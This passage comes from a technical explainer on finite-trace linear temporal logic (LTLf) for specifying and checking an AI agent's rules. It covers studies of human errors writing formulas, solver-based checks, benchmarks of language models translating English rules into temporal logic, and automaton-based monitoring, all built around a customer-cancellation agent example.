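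Joining the nine formulas with ∧ gives one formula for the whole paragraph. Keeping the separate formulas is also useful, because a violation of the conjunction doesn't show which requirement failed. The good trace, {v}, {k}, {c}, {p}, {r, t}, satisfies all nine. The bad trace, {v}, {c}, {k}, {w}, {p}, violates five: the agent cancels before the customer confirms, charges after the withdrawal, sends no receipt, doesn't delete the record and doesn't finish by closing the ticket.

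### How often people get it wrong

The most direct evidence on LTLf comes from the 2024 study by Greenman and colleagues, whose ice-cream example appeared above. They collected over 3,000 responses by running their surveys five times. Two surveys were homework in successive years of a UK university course on self-programming agents, whose students had attended lectures on both LTL and LTLf. Another went to attendees of a 2023 symposium on LTLf in artificial intelligence. The last two were homework in a US undergraduate course on embedded systems. Those students worked only in LTL, first after reading a textbook and then after a lecture.

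The questions were about simple devices, such as a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. They came in five types:

- Matching: does this trace satisfy this formula?
- Describing: put a formula into English.
- Writing: turn an English sentence into a formula, or say that no formula expresses it.
- Explaining: why does this formula reject this trace?
- Equations: does an equivalence hold in LTLf?

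The table gives the percentage of wrong responses for each type.

| Group | People | Responses | Matching | Describing | Writing | Explaining | Equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK course, 2023 | 22 | 1,132 | 2% | 16% | 21% | 20% | 7% |
| UK course, 2024 | 18 | 693 | 3% | 16% | 25% | 4% | 7% |
| Symposium | 24 | 455 | 8% | 20% | 34% | 22% | 21% |
| US novices, before the lecture | 31 | 403 | 27% | 48% | 66% | – | – |
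| US novices, after the lecture | 24 | 456 | 20% | 39% | 63% | – | – |

In every group, writing formulas was the hardest task. The comparisons between groups are much weaker. Symposium attendees had 15 minutes to answer a random subset of the questions, and only ten finished in time. Six of the 24 responded after the event and may have been colleagues of attendees. The students did the survey as homework, shortly after lectures. So the table doesn't show that researchers understand LTLf less well than students do. The novices' second survey had harder questions than their first, which may hide some improvement. The drop from 20% to 4% for explanations probably reflects the 2023 switch to multiple choice, where more than one option was sometimes reasonable.

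The first three groups' percentages for writing formulas also combine the two logics, since each question asked for both an LTL formula and an LTLf formula. Even so, people who knew the logics got between a fifth and a third of these formulas wrong when working from one-sentence descriptions.

**Wrong trace length** was the most common error that the researchers could classify in the LTLf surveys. One question asked for a description of red ∧ ¬X blue. Four answers said that the second state must not be blue, which implies that there is a second state, although the one-step trace {red} satisfies the formula. Another question asked for a formula meaning that blue is on in the first state, off in the second, and alternates from then on. Nine answers had this form:

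blue ∧ G(blue → weak next (¬blue ∧ weak next blue))

This formula accepts {blue}, a trace with no second state. Adding "∧ X true" would correct it. The same formula with X in place of weak next is correct in LTL, so someone who learned to write it there has good reason to think it's right.

Six wrong answers came from trying to describe a final state in LTL. When asked for an LTL formula for "green is on in the final state", these respondents wrote F G green, which is correct in LTLf. The right answer was that LTL can't express the sentence, because its traces are infinite and have no final state.

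**"Red is on exactly once"** led 14 people to write

F(red ∧ X G ¬red)

Those 14 people gave 24 wrong responses because most of them answered for both logics. The formula requires red to be on at some step and off at every later step. It doesn't restrict earlier steps, so the trace {red}, {red}, {} satisfies it. A rule of this form about fees would let an agent charge a customer twice. Under LTLf, the formula also wrongly rejects the one-step trace {red}, because the strong next requires a further step. A correct version is ¬red U (red ∧ weak next G ¬red).

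In the 2022 study, Greenman and colleagues found this mistake among both students and formal-methods researchers. They noticed that the formula would be correct if F referred to the first step where red is on, which suggests why the mistake is so natural. People seem to read "eventually red, and then never again" as referring to one particular red light, but F can refer to any step that makes the rest of the formula true.

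That study ran in four rounds. In the first, 90 students wrote questions for each other, which produced a list of likely misconceptions. The later rounds tested 57 more students, 29 researchers who had used LTL before, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. In both of these student groups, 47% of the written formulas were wrong, compared with 28% for the researchers. All three groups made fewer errors when translating formulas into English, with 23% and 24% wrong for the students and 15% for the researchers.

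The most common error in writing formulas was leaving out G, which happened in at least one answer to every writing question. When reading formulas, half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 treated U as if it were W, overlooking that the second condition must eventually hold. Some people wrote x ∧ y for "x and then y", which requires both to hold at the same step. Others assumed that a light stays as it is unless the formula mentions it, but in both LTL and LTLf, a proposition the formula doesn't mention can change at every step.

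Some unexpected answers were reasonable. For "Blue will turn on", the researchers wanted F blue, but some respondents wrote ¬blue ∧ F blue, reasoning that a light can only turn on if it's off. The researchers counted these answers separately.

A missing G was also the most common error in the LTL Tutor, a free website that grew out of this research. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 254 users had answered 2,261 questions by April 2025, 23% of them incorrectly. Of the wrong answers, 29% involved assuming a G that wasn't there, such as reading G(x → y) as G(x → G y). The questions are multiple choice, and the tutor builds the wrong options from known misconceptions and gives users more questions of the kinds they find hard, so these percentages partly reflect its choice of questions. The error would still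 be serious for the cancellation agent. G(w → ¬p) looks like a ban on fees after a withdrawal, but it only forbids a fee in the same step as the withdrawal, so the bad trace satisfies it.

### Checks that a program can run

Programs that decide whether any trace satisfies a formula, usually called solvers, can find some of these errors.

The simplest check is whether the formulas are **satisfiable** together. The nine formulas above are, and the shortest trace that satisfies them is {t}, in which the agent closes the ticket and does nothing else. This is typical, because most rules only require something once a trigger has occurred. A more useful check adds the trigger, here F c, so that the solver has to find a run that includes a cancellation. Without the assumptions about labelling, it could return the single step {v, k, c, p, r, t}, where everything happens at once. If we also add formulas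 such as G ¬(k ∧ c) to keep separate events in separate steps, the shortest solution is the good trace, or the same trace with its first two steps swapped.

**Consistency** between rules is also a question of satisfiability. Suppose the company adds "After closing the ticket, send a receipt" and someone writes it as G(t → X F r). This formula and F(last ∧ t) are each satisfiable, but no trace satisfies both, because a run that ends with the ticket closing has no later step for the receipt. Checking the rules in pairs isn't enough, since any two of F p, G(p → F r) and G ¬r are compatible but all three together are not.

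Some conflicts affect only certain runs. If the company decides to charge for every cancellation, the new rule G(c → F p) clashes with G(w → G ¬p) whenever a customer withdraws consent before the agent cancels. The full set of rules is still satisfiable, again by {t}, so to find the conflict we have to add the situation itself, F(w ∧ F c). The solver then finds no satisfying trace.

A solver can also miss conflicts that arise when someone doesn't cooperate. Our rules require a deletion after every withdrawal and a verification before any deletion. If a customer withdraws consent and hangs up before the agent can verify them, the agent can't comply with both rules. The solver reports no conflict, because a trace in which the verification succeeds can satisfy both rules.

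A rule of the form "whenever A, then B" is **vacuously satisfied** when it holds only because A never happens, as with G(w → G ¬p) on the good trace. One test is to replace the part after the arrow with "false". If the trace still satisfies the formula, A never happened. Nothing is wrong with such a run, but it provides no evidence that the agent respects withdrawals.

The solver can also check whether a rule can ever be violated, by looking for a trace that satisfies the labelling assumptions and the negation of the rule. There is no such trace for the mistaken ban G(w → ¬p), because a withdrawal and a fee never share a step under our labelling. A rule is redundant if no trace breaks it while satisfying all the others. For instance, the ¬p in our first formula adds nothing, because no fee may come before a cancellation and no cancellation may come before verification. Keeping it does no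 harm, and it would matter if the company later dropped the link between fees and cancellations.

These checks don't detect every misunderstanding. A satisfiability check would catch G(blue ∧ X ¬blue), which two people in the 2024 study wrote for a light that alternates, because blue would have to be both on and off at the second step. But F(p ∧ X G ¬p), the faulty version of "exactly one fee", passes every check described so far, because it can be true, can be false, and has no trigger that might fail to occur. A common mistake in the 2022 study was G red U ¬red, for a light that stays on until it goes off. The paper calls this formula unsatisfiable, but it is true whenever red is off at the first step, so a satisfiability check would miss it too. Greenman and colleagues point out that a formula can pass such checks and still be wrong because its author misunderstood the logic.

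### Showing traces to the person who made the request

Asking whoever wrote the instructions whether the formulas are right may not be a reliable check. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well people could check specifications in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL for numerical signals with time limits. They gave 62 people specifications for a team's moves in a grid game of capture the flag, and asked whether every plan that satisfied each specification would win, some would lose, or no plan could satisfy it. Participants were right 45% of the time on average, compared with about 33% for guessing evenly among the three answers.

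Participants tended to approve specifications. They did well on valid ones, but when a specification allowed the team to lose, they were wrong more often than right. They were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat. Rewriting the formulas as indented English or as decision trees made no significant difference, which suggests that paraphrasing may not solve the problem. This task is harder than describing a short formula because it requires thinking through all the plans that a specification allows, so the 45% isn't comparable with the reading results above. But it is close to what someone does when approving rules for an agent. Siu and colleagues also looked at 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed formal specifications were interpretable, and none had tested the claim on people other than the authors.

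Judging concrete examples seems to work better. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues) presents PICK, a tool that starts with several candidate formulas and has the user accept or reject examples that satisfy some candidates but not others. To separate candidates A and B, it searches for an example that satisfies A ∧ ¬B or B ∧ ¬A. Each judgement counts for or against every candidate, and PICK drops a candidate after enough judgements against it.

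In the LTL experiment, 50 online workers, recruited without regard to whether they knew LTL, judged traces for three descriptions. The candidate formulas came from people in the 2022 and 2024 studies, who had written them for the same descriptions. The workers ended up with the correct formula 56% of the time, while the trained participants in those studies had written a correct one 43% and 44% of the time. Most of the difference came from the description "red is on in exactly one state", and the results for the other two did not differ significantly. The comparison also makes the tool look better than it is, because the correct formula was always among the candidates, and recognising the right behaviour is easier than writing a formula.

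The experiments with regular expressions and access-control policies had a proper control group, who chose from a list of candidates without seeing examples. People who judged examples did better on every problem, though the difference was not always significant. For one regular expression, the share of correct choices was 22% in the control group and between 60% and 72% among people who judged examples. They were also much more likely to notice when none of the candidates was right.

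This takes some patience. Prasad and colleagues report a median of 13 judgements for the LTL description with nine candidates, 10 for the one with seven, and 8 for the one with three. Because 44% of the final answers were still wrong, accepted traces can't replace the other checks.

The same method works for LTLf and needs no special software beyond a solver. A person writes the formula and a few plausible wrong versions, then asks the solver for short traces that satisfy some of these formulas but not others. The tutor's rules for building wrong answers suggest good versions to try: remove a G, remove an F, swap G and F, or move a condition out of the right-hand side of an until. For G(p → F r), removing the G leaves p → F r, which accepts a run where the agent charges at step 4 and never sends a receipt. Removing the F leaves G(p → r), which rejects the good trace because the receipt comes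 one step after the fee. For LTLf, one should also try replacing X with weak next, and include very short traces and traces where a trigger occurs at the last step.

The person who made the request should see each trace as a short story, without the notation. Here are five for the cancellation agent. In each, the agent first verifies the customer and the customer confirms. The last column contains answers the company might give.

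| What happens next | Trace | Nine formulas | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent closes the ticket without cancelling | {v}, {k}, {t} | accept | reject |
| The agent cancels, charges the fee twice, then sends one receipt and closes the ticket | {v}, {k}, {c}, {p}, {p}, {r, t} | accept | reject |
| The agent cancels, the customer withdraws consent, and the agent deletes the record and closes the ticket without charging | {v}, {k}, {c}, {w}, {d}, {t} | accept | accept |
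| The agent cancels, the customer withdraws consent, and the agent charges anyway, sends a receipt, deletes the record and closes the ticket | {v}, {k}, {c}, {w}, {p}, {r}, {d}, {t} | reject | reject |
| The agent cancels, charges, closes the ticket and then sends the receipt | {v}, {k}, {c}, {p}, {t}, {r} | reject | reject |

Resolving the two disagreements requires two more formulas. The first, F k → F(c ∨ w), requires the agent to cancel if the customer confirms, unless the customer withdraws consent. The second, ¬F(p ∧ X F p), limits the agent to one fee. The original paragraph included neither requirement, presumably because the company thought them too obvious to mention, so even a perfect translation would have left them out.

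## How well do language models translate descriptions into temporal logic?

People who know LTL get between a fifth and a third of short formulas wrong. In tests published since 2023, language models' accuracy at translating descriptions into temporal logic ranges from below 15% to above 99%. They do best on short instructions from a narrow domain, and much worse when the formula is complicated or when they have to match everyday phrases to a system's own propositions. Most of the tests also evaluate formulas over infinite traces, so a formula marked correct can still be wrong on a finite trace.

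### From sentence to formula

English, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, divide the job into four steps:

- Lifting replaces each phrase that describes a fact or an event with a placeholder.
- Translation turns the rest of the sentence into a formula about the placeholders.
- Grounding replaces each placeholder with one of the system's propositions.
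- Verification checks the finished formula, for example against traces.

Suppose a company tells its cancellation agent: "Whenever you bill the caller, eventually email a confirmation of payment."

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Lifting | Whenever prop_1, eventually prop_2 |
| Translation | G(prop_1 → F prop_2) |
| Grounding | G(p → F r) |
| Verification | satisfied on the good trace, violated on the bad trace |

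A model can make mistakes at each of the first three steps, and the two traces from the cancellation example reveal only some of them.

| Error | Resulting formula | Good trace | Bad trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting: the first placeholder swallows the word "whenever" | p ∧ F r | violated | violated |
| Translation: the model drops the condition | G F r | satisfied | violated |
| Grounding: the model matches "confirmation" with k, the customer confirming | G(p → F k) | violated | violated |

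The good trace should satisfy the rule, so it exposes the lifting and grounding errors. G F r passes both checks because the good trace happens to end with a receipt. The verification step therefore misses this error. Catching it requires another trace, such as {v}, {k}, {t}, where the agent charges no fee and so owes no receipt. The correct formula accepts this trace, and G F r rejects it.

In *LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026), a small model made this error on three of six sentences of the form "Every message is eventually delivered", translating them as G F delivered, G F shipped and G F completed. It translated the other three correctly.

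### Matching phrases to propositions

English and colleagues built a benchmark, VLTL-Bench, to measure the steps separately. It has 43 sentence templates with their formulas, 36 of them from a test set that Cosler, Hahn and colleagues collected from experts for *nl2spec* (2023). A program fills the templates with actions and objects from one of three settings: a warehouse, a search-and-rescue mission and a set of traffic lights. Each setting has over 7,000 examples, each with one trace that satisfies the formula and one that violates it.

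These are the best scores for each step, which come from different models:

| Step | Search and rescue | Traffic lights | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting (average overlap with the correct phrases) | 94.4% | 96.6% | 93.1% |
| Translation, given correct placeholders | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Grounding, single phrases | 82.3% | 69.5% | 34.4% |
| Grounding, every phrase in the sentence | 68.6% | 51.4% | 13.0% |
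| All steps together | 54.4% | 60.1% | 46.2% |

Grounding is clearly the weak step, but it would probably be easier for most agents than the table suggests. In the warehouse, a model has to work out that "long chair" means `bench` and "glass for alcoholic beverage" means `wine_glass`. English and colleagues tried adding a description of the setting to the prompt, but the version printed in the paper lists only the possible actions and the kinds of target, so the model still had to guess the objects' names. The warehouse data contains about 5,000 different propositions, while the cancellation agent has eight, which a prompt can easily define. The models were also fairly old and mostly small (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini).

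The perfect scores for translation come from a small model trained for this task. It had probably seen all the templates in training, with different actions and objects, so the scores are weak evidence of how well it translates unfamiliar sentences.

The last row probably overstates the models' accuracy. It lists 46.2% of the warehouse formulas as correct, although the models grounded at most 13.0% of the sentences completely. The scoring probably explains the gap, because the figures for all steps together are almost identical to the share of formulas that gave the right result on both example traces. Wrong formulas can pass this test. For example, one warehouse rule requires the robot to be doing one of three permitted actions at every step. If the model misnames one of the actions, the formula can still accept a trace that uses the other two and reject a trace that uses none.

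### Complicated formulas

*End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, June 2026) tests translation with a much wider range of formulas. The researchers generated 897 different formulas at random, discarding any that were trivial or impossible to satisfy, and added 578 rewritten versions with the same meaning. Fixed rules turned each formula into stilted English, and three language models paraphrased the result, for a total of 5,900 sentences. The sentences keep their placeholders, so this part of the study doesn't test grounding.

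Five models translated the sentences back into formulas, first with instructions only and then with a few examples in the prompt. A program checked whether each translation was equivalent to the original formula. The table also gives the models' scores on the VLTL-Bench templates.

| Model | New benchmark, no examples | New benchmark, with examples | VLTL-Bench, no examples | VLTL-Bench, with examples |
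|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.7% | 69.0% | 69.0% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 66.8% | 73.8% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.0% | 59.4% | 71.4% | 73.8% |
| Mistral Medium | 51.3% | 53.5% | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.5% | 46.7% | 66.7% | 69.0% |

Bayat and colleagues then used a regression to find which features of a formula predict failure, holding the others fixed. The strongest predictor was the size of the smallest automaton they could build for the formula, which roughly measures how much a checker has to keep track of. An increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of a correct translation by about 0.44, which would lower a 67% chance of success to about 47%. The corresponding factors were 0.65 for the length of the shortest equivalent formula in the benchmark and 0.77 for the number of temporal operators nested inside each other. The length of the English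 sentence had little effect, and was significant for only one of the five models.

These results favour giving a model one requirement at a time, although Bayat and colleagues didn't test this. They also suggest that ordinary rules should be easier to translate than the benchmark's formulas, which have up to 80 operators and propositions in total. Eight of the nine formulas for the cancellation agent have between five and eight. However, the best models still got about a quarter of the VLTL-Bench templates wrong, even though these are shorter than many of the random formulas.

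Some of the failures come from the sentences being translated. Bayat and colleagues reviewed every paraphrase that all five models had mistranslated and rewrote 29.3% of the paraphrases in the benchmark, which raised average scores by 9 to 11 percentage points. Rewording a temporal rule without changing its meaning is evidently hard for language models too, so it's risky to let one reword instructions before translating them.

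In a final test, the placeholders stood for coloured regions on a robot's map, and Claude Opus 4.7 translated 48.4% of the instructions correctly. Bayat and colleagues attribute the drop to grounding, which here means matching phrases to regions. But there were only five colours to match, and another model had reworded the sentences again, which may have changed what some of them meant.

"If" also has different meanings in the two benchmarks. In one VLTL-Bench template, if one thing holds and another holds next, a third holds in the step after that. Its formula begins with G, so the rule applies throughout the run. An example in Bayat and colleagues' prompt is "If prop_1 holds, then from that point on prop_2 must always hold", with the formula prop_1 → G prop_2, which applies only if prop_1 is true at the first step. A model that follows one convention will fail under the other. The second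 convention would drop the outer G from the consent rule. A prompt for translating rules should therefore specify that each rule applies at every step unless the rule itself indicates otherwise.

### Grammar rules and worked examples

Andresel and colleagues tested two main ways to improve translations from models small enough to run on a company's own computers. Constrained generation blocks any next word or symbol that could not continue a valid formula. Retrieval searches a library of 137 sentences with known formulas and adds the most similar ones to the prompt.

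The table shows results for four models tested on 70 sentences. Each cell gives the percentage of outputs that were valid formulas, followed by the percentage with the correct meaning.

| Model | No aids | Grammar in the prompt and constrained generation | The same, with retrieved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95.7 / 68.5 | 97.1 / 50.0 | 95.7 / 75.7 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 51.4 / 31.4 | 85.7 / 27.1 | 92.8 / 67.1 |
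| Mistral-7B | 10.0 / 7.1 | 15.7 / 5.7 | 87.1 / 38.5 |
| Phi-3-mini-4B | 47.1 / 24.2 | 55.7 / 15.7 | 90.0 / 60.0 |

With the grammar, all four models produced more valid formulas but fewer correct ones. The constraints may not have caused this drop in correctness, because putting the grammar in the prompt without the constraints lowered the scores even further. Nearly all of the improvement came from the examples.

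The examples helped most when they closely matched the test sentences. The best setup got 75.0% of Cosler and colleagues' 36 sentences right, but 15 of those sentences matched the structure of an example in the library. When Andresel and colleagues removed the matching examples, accuracy fell to 50.0%, or 63.9% if they also accepted other reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. This overlap is a flaw in a benchmark, but a company could benefit from the same effect by building a library of rules it has already checked.

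A library also determines how the model interprets ambiguous wording. "Whenever a and b do not hold" can mean that both are false or that at least one is. The model used the interpretation in the stored example, and when Andresel and colleagues changed that example's formula, the translation changed too. A mistake in the library would carry over into translations in the same way.

Their system also checks whether a set of translated rules is satisfiable, which occasionally reveals a mistranslation. For example, it translated "No request shall be granted" as G ¬request, which bans making requests. The solver found that this conflicted with another rule, under which some request would be made. The original rules also conflicted, but for a different reason, so an engineer would have to read the solver's explanation to notice the error. With other wordings, one version of the system joined the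 rules with "or" instead of "and", which can hide a conflict.

### Code, user edits and requests for help

Rabiei, A.R. and colleagues (2025), in *LTLCodeGen*, have the model write a short Python program instead of a formula. In this style, the receipt rule would be

`ltl_always(ltl_imply(fee, ltl_eventually(receipt)))`

The language model writes a Python program that produces the formula when run. Language models are trained on far more Python than temporal logic. If the program contains an error, the error message goes back to the model for another attempt.

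Rabiei and colleagues gave a robot 45 navigation tasks and compared this code-based method with one where the model writes the formula directly. On 15 tasks with strict ordering or repeated visits, GPT-4o succeeded every time with code and 46.7% of the time without it. On ten vague requests, such as a wish to watch a romantic comedy on Valentine's Day, it succeeded 70% of the time with code and 60% without it. None of the programs led to an invalid formula.

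The results for the smaller GPT-4o-mini show the limits of this method. When it wrote formulas directly, 60% of its answers to the ordering tasks were invalid. Using code instead eliminated the invalid answers, but the success rate rose only from two tasks in 15 to four in 15. Valid formulas with the wrong meaning, which are harder to notice, had apparently replaced most of the invalid ones.

Explaining the instruction before translating it also seems to help. The model normally writes this explanation in a comment before the code, and without it, GPT-4o's success on the ordering tasks fell from 100% to 60%. Bayat and colleagues prompted for the formula alone, which may have lowered the scores they reported.

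An earlier approach by Cosler and colleagues relies on the user. Their tool shows how it translated each part of the sentence, for example "do not hold at the same time" as ¬(g0 ∧ g1). The user corrects, adds or deletes these partial translations, and the model translates the sentence again. With Codex, an OpenAI model from that period, the tool translated 44.4% of the 36 expert sentences correctly at the first attempt and 86.1% after a user's corrections. With GPT-3.5, the figure rose from 33.3% to only 58.3%.

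Partial translations are easier to check than a whole formula, but the user still has to be able to read them. Bayat and colleagues instead translate the finished formula back into English by fixed rules and ask the user to approve the English. But their rules turn φ U ψ into "φ holds until ψ holds". Many people read "until" as W, so they would approve a U formula they didn't intend.

Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ConformalNL2LTL*, ask the user only when the model is uncertain. Their system builds the formula one operator or proposition at a time:

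1. GPT-4o answers the question "what comes next?" ten times. The share of valid answers that agree serves as a measure of confidence.
2. The system keeps every answer whose share reaches a threshold. If only one remains, it becomes part of the formula.
3. If several remain, a second model, DeepSeek v3, goes through the same procedure, and the system keeps the answers that both models support.
4. If there is still more than one, the user chooses. If none is right, the user stops the translation, which counts as a failure.

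The threshold comes from 200 tasks with known formulas. For each task, the researchers record the lowest share that the correct answer received from either model at any point. For a target of 95%, they set the threshold so that the correct answer would have been kept at every point in at least 191 of the 200 tasks. A new task of the same kind then has at least a 95% chance of being translated correctly, if the user always picks the correct answer when it is available.

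In tests, targets of 95%, 97% and 99% gave actual success rates of 94.4%, 96.8% and 99.2%. The user had to help with at most 4% of the tasks. Without the second model, this rose to between 30% and 37%. When GPT-4o simply took its most frequent answer each time and nobody helped, it got 87.4% right. Many of the remaining errors were misplaced brackets. For "Go to monument 3, take a picture and stay there", the model wrote

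F(monument_3 ∧ photo) ∧ G monument_3

This requires the robot to be at the monument from the first step. The correct formula is F(monument_3 ∧ photo ∧ G monument_3).

The 95% guarantee is an average over tasks like the 200 used to set the threshold, so it doesn't apply to the hard tasks alone or to any particular formula. It also depends on how the people who prepared those tasks read ambiguous sentences. When Sundarsingh and colleagues kept the threshold from delivery tasks but tested the system on communication, conversation and exploration, the success rates were 79.5%, 80.5% and 84.5%. The system flagged just 3.5% to 6% of these tasks for human help, so most errors came without warning. To set the threshold properly for a new agent, a company would need a few hundred rules with checked formulas, which few companies are likely to have.

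### Do the scores carry over to LTLf?

None of these six papers reports scores under LTLf or on a test set of Declare constraints. Bayat and colleagues check equivalence with Spot over infinite traces. English and colleagues also define their formulas over infinite traces, although they supply example traces. Rabiei and colleagues come closest to a finite reading, because they judge whether the robot's actual path did what the user asked. They assume that a finite part of the path can show that a formula is true, as it can for F r. This doesn't hold for a prohibition such as "do not go by the chair", which appears in one of their example tasks.

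The difference matters mainly at the last step. In the first two rows of this table, a benchmark would mark the model's formula as correct even though the formula gives the wrong result on a finite trace. In the third row, a benchmark would reject a formula that is correct in LTLf.

| Rule | Reference formula | Model's formula | Equivalent in LTL? | Under LTLf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a withdrawal, no more fees | G(w → ¬X F p) | G(w → X G ¬p) | yes | On {v}, {w}, the reference is satisfied and the model's formula is violated |
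| A receipt comes directly after every fee | G(p → X r) | G(p → ¬X ¬r) | yes | On {c}, {p}, the reference is violated and the model's formula is satisfied |
| The system ends up safe for good | F G safe | G F safe | no | The formulas are equivalent |

In the first row, the customer withdraws consent and hangs up. The model's formula requires another step after the withdrawal, so the agent fails even though it charged nothing. Andresel and colleagues' system produced a formula like this when it translated "After p, always q" as G(p → X G q). In the second row, an agent that ends the run without sending a receipt still satisfies the model's formula.

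The new benchmark contains pairs of this kind by design. In many of their 578 rewritten formulas, Bayat and colleagues move negations inwards until each one stands directly before a proposition. This turns ¬X a into X ¬a, which isn't equivalent in LTLf. Random generation can also produce formulas such as G X a, which no finite trace satisfies.

A "correct" verdict does carry over to finite traces if neither formula contains X. Bauer and Haslum showed that repeating a finite trace's last state forever doesn't change whether such a formula holds, so two such formulas that agree on all infinite traces must agree on all finite ones. The verdict also carries over if both formulas are insensitive to infiniteness, as most of the cancellation agent's rules are.

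Even then, the reference formula may not match what the user wants for a run that ends. Cosler and colleagues' main example is a rule that two grants never hold at the same time until it is allowed, written as G(¬(g0 ∧ g1) U a). On a finite trace, this formula requires the permission a to hold at the last step, as G F a does. A user who only wanted to forbid simultaneous grants before permission would have to write ¬(g0 ∧ g1) W a.

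Rescoring the existing benchmarks would take little work. One could apply the translation f to the model's formula and the reference formula, then use an ordinary LTL tool to check whether they agree on every trace with a proper end marker. Someone would also have to review the reference formulas that contain X or nest G and F, and revise the prompts to explain that runs end, that X requires a next step, and that weak next is available as a separate operator.

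A model can instead choose a Declare pattern and fill in its propositions. Cosler and colleagues tested a tool that works this way, NL2LTL by Fuggitti and Chakraborti. It translated only one of their 36 sentences correctly, largely because its patterns couldn't express most of them. This result is weak evidence of how the tool would handle everyday business rules, which fit the patterns much more often. The approach has an advantage for LTLf because an expert can check the last-step behaviour of each pattern once. The model then only has to choose the pattern, put the propositions in the right order and ground them correctly.

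## How is a trace checked, and what can be concluded before it ends?

To check a finished trace, a program can start at the last step and work backwards. A trace still in progress has no last step yet, so the program has to read it forwards. It does this by turning the formula into an automaton, which can sometimes show long before the run ends whether the full trace will satisfy the formula.

### Working backwards from the last step

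The truth conditions for F, G and U refer to all later steps, but a program doesn't have to search through them. The truth value of a formula at one step depends only on that step and the next:

| Formula | Before the last step, true when | At the last step, true when |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | φ is true at the next step | never |
| weak next φ | φ is true at the next step | always |
| F φ | φ is true now, or F φ is true at the next step | φ is true |
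| G φ | φ is true now, and G φ is true at the next step | φ is true |
| φ U ψ | ψ is true now, or φ is true now and φ U ψ is true at the next step | ψ is true |
| φ W ψ | ψ is true now, or φ is true now and φ W ψ is true at the next step | φ or ψ is true |

The program fills in a grid with a row for each subformula and a column for each step, starting with the last column. Here is the grid for ¬c W k, "no cancellation until the customer confirms", on the bad trace from the cancellation example:

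| | Step 1: {v} | Step 2: {c} | Step 3: {k} | Step 4: {w} | Step 5: {p} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | false | true | false | false | false |
| ¬c | true | false | true | true | true |
| k | false | false | true | false | false |
| ¬c W k | false | false | true | true | true |

In the bottom row, the value at step 5 is true because there is no cancellation there, and it stays true at steps 4 and 3. At step 2 the agent cancels without a confirmation, so the value is false. Step 1 has no confirmation either, so it takes the same value as step 2. The verdict is the value at step 1, so the trace violates the rule.

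The table has one cell for each subformula at each step, which makes 20 cells here. G(p → F r) has five subformulas, so checking it on a trace of 10,000 steps takes 50,000 cells. A program that searched forward from every step could examine about 50 million pairs of steps. The table method also needs little memory, because each column depends only on the one to its right.

The definitions that Elkoussy and Perez give for finished agent traces lead to the same verdicts. (One remark in their paper could mislead, though. It describes their X, which is false at the end of the trace, as "sometimes written" with a subscript w, and other authors use a w for weak next.)

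### From formula to automaton

The program can also apply the same rules forwards through the trace. If r hasn't held yet, the program can record F r as an obligation for the rest of the trace. De Giacomo and colleagues build automata this way in their 2014 paper.

Suppose the rule is G(p → F r) and the first step is {p}. The rule requires p → F r to hold now and G(p → F r) to hold on the rest of the trace. Since p is true and r is false, F r must also hold on the rest of the trace. If the next step contains r, the agent has met F r, and only G(p → F r) remains. Each set of formulas that still have to hold is a state of the automaton.

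A state is accepting, meaning a run may end there, if all its obligations came from a weak next. Such obligations, for example a continuing G, lapse if there is no further step, but obligations from a strong next, such as F r, do not.

Some formulas can still be satisfied in more than one way after a step. For example, after a step {c}, the formula F(c ∧ X p), "at some point the agent cancels and charges the fee directly afterwards", is satisfied if p holds at the next step or if the rest of the trace satisfies the whole formula. Representing each possibility as a separate state gives a **nondeterministic finite automaton (NFA)**, which can move from one state to several and accepts a trace if at least one path ends in an accepting state.

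To get a deterministic automaton (DFA), the program tracks all the possible states and treats each set of them as a single state. After {c}, the set contains both possibilities. If the next step is {p}, the first has succeeded. If it is {k}, the first has failed and only the second remains.

Both stages can make the automaton much larger. These are approximate upper limits:

| Stage | What one state represents | Most states for m subformulas | For m = 5 |
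|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting rules | one subformula | m | 5 |
| NFA | a set of subformulas still to satisfy | 2^m | 32 |
| DFA | a set of NFA states | 2^(2^m) | about 4.3 billion |

Ordinary rules stay far below these limits. G(p → F r) has five subformulas, and its DFA has two states. Of the nine formulas for the cancellation agent, six need three states each and three need two. Running the nine automata side by side takes 24 states in total, while a single automaton for their conjunction needs at most 5,832.

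### Two automata by hand

For the receipt rule, **G(p → F r)**, the only thing to keep track of is whether a receipt is outstanding.

| State | Accepting? | Effect of the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing owed (start) | yes | moves to "receipt owed" if the step contains p but not r |
| Receipt owed | no | moves to "nothing owed" if the step contains r |

On any other step, the automaton stays in its current state. A second fee while a receipt is outstanding adds F r to a set that already contains it, so the state doesn't change and one receipt can cover several fees.

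The confirmation rule, **¬c W k**, needs three states:

| State | Accepting? | Effect of the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting (start) | yes | moves to "released" if the step contains k, and to "violated" if it contains c but not k |
| Released | yes | stays |
| Violated | no | stays |

For ¬c U k, the states and moves are the same, but "waiting" is not accepting, because U requires the confirmation to arrive.

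Here are both automata on the two example traces, with the state after each step:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Good trace** | {v} | {k} | {c} | {p} | {r, t} |
| G(p → F r) | nothing owed | nothing owed | nothing owed | receipt owed | nothing owed |
| ¬c W k | waiting | released | released | released | released |
| **Bad trace** | {v} | {c} | {k} | {w} | {p} |
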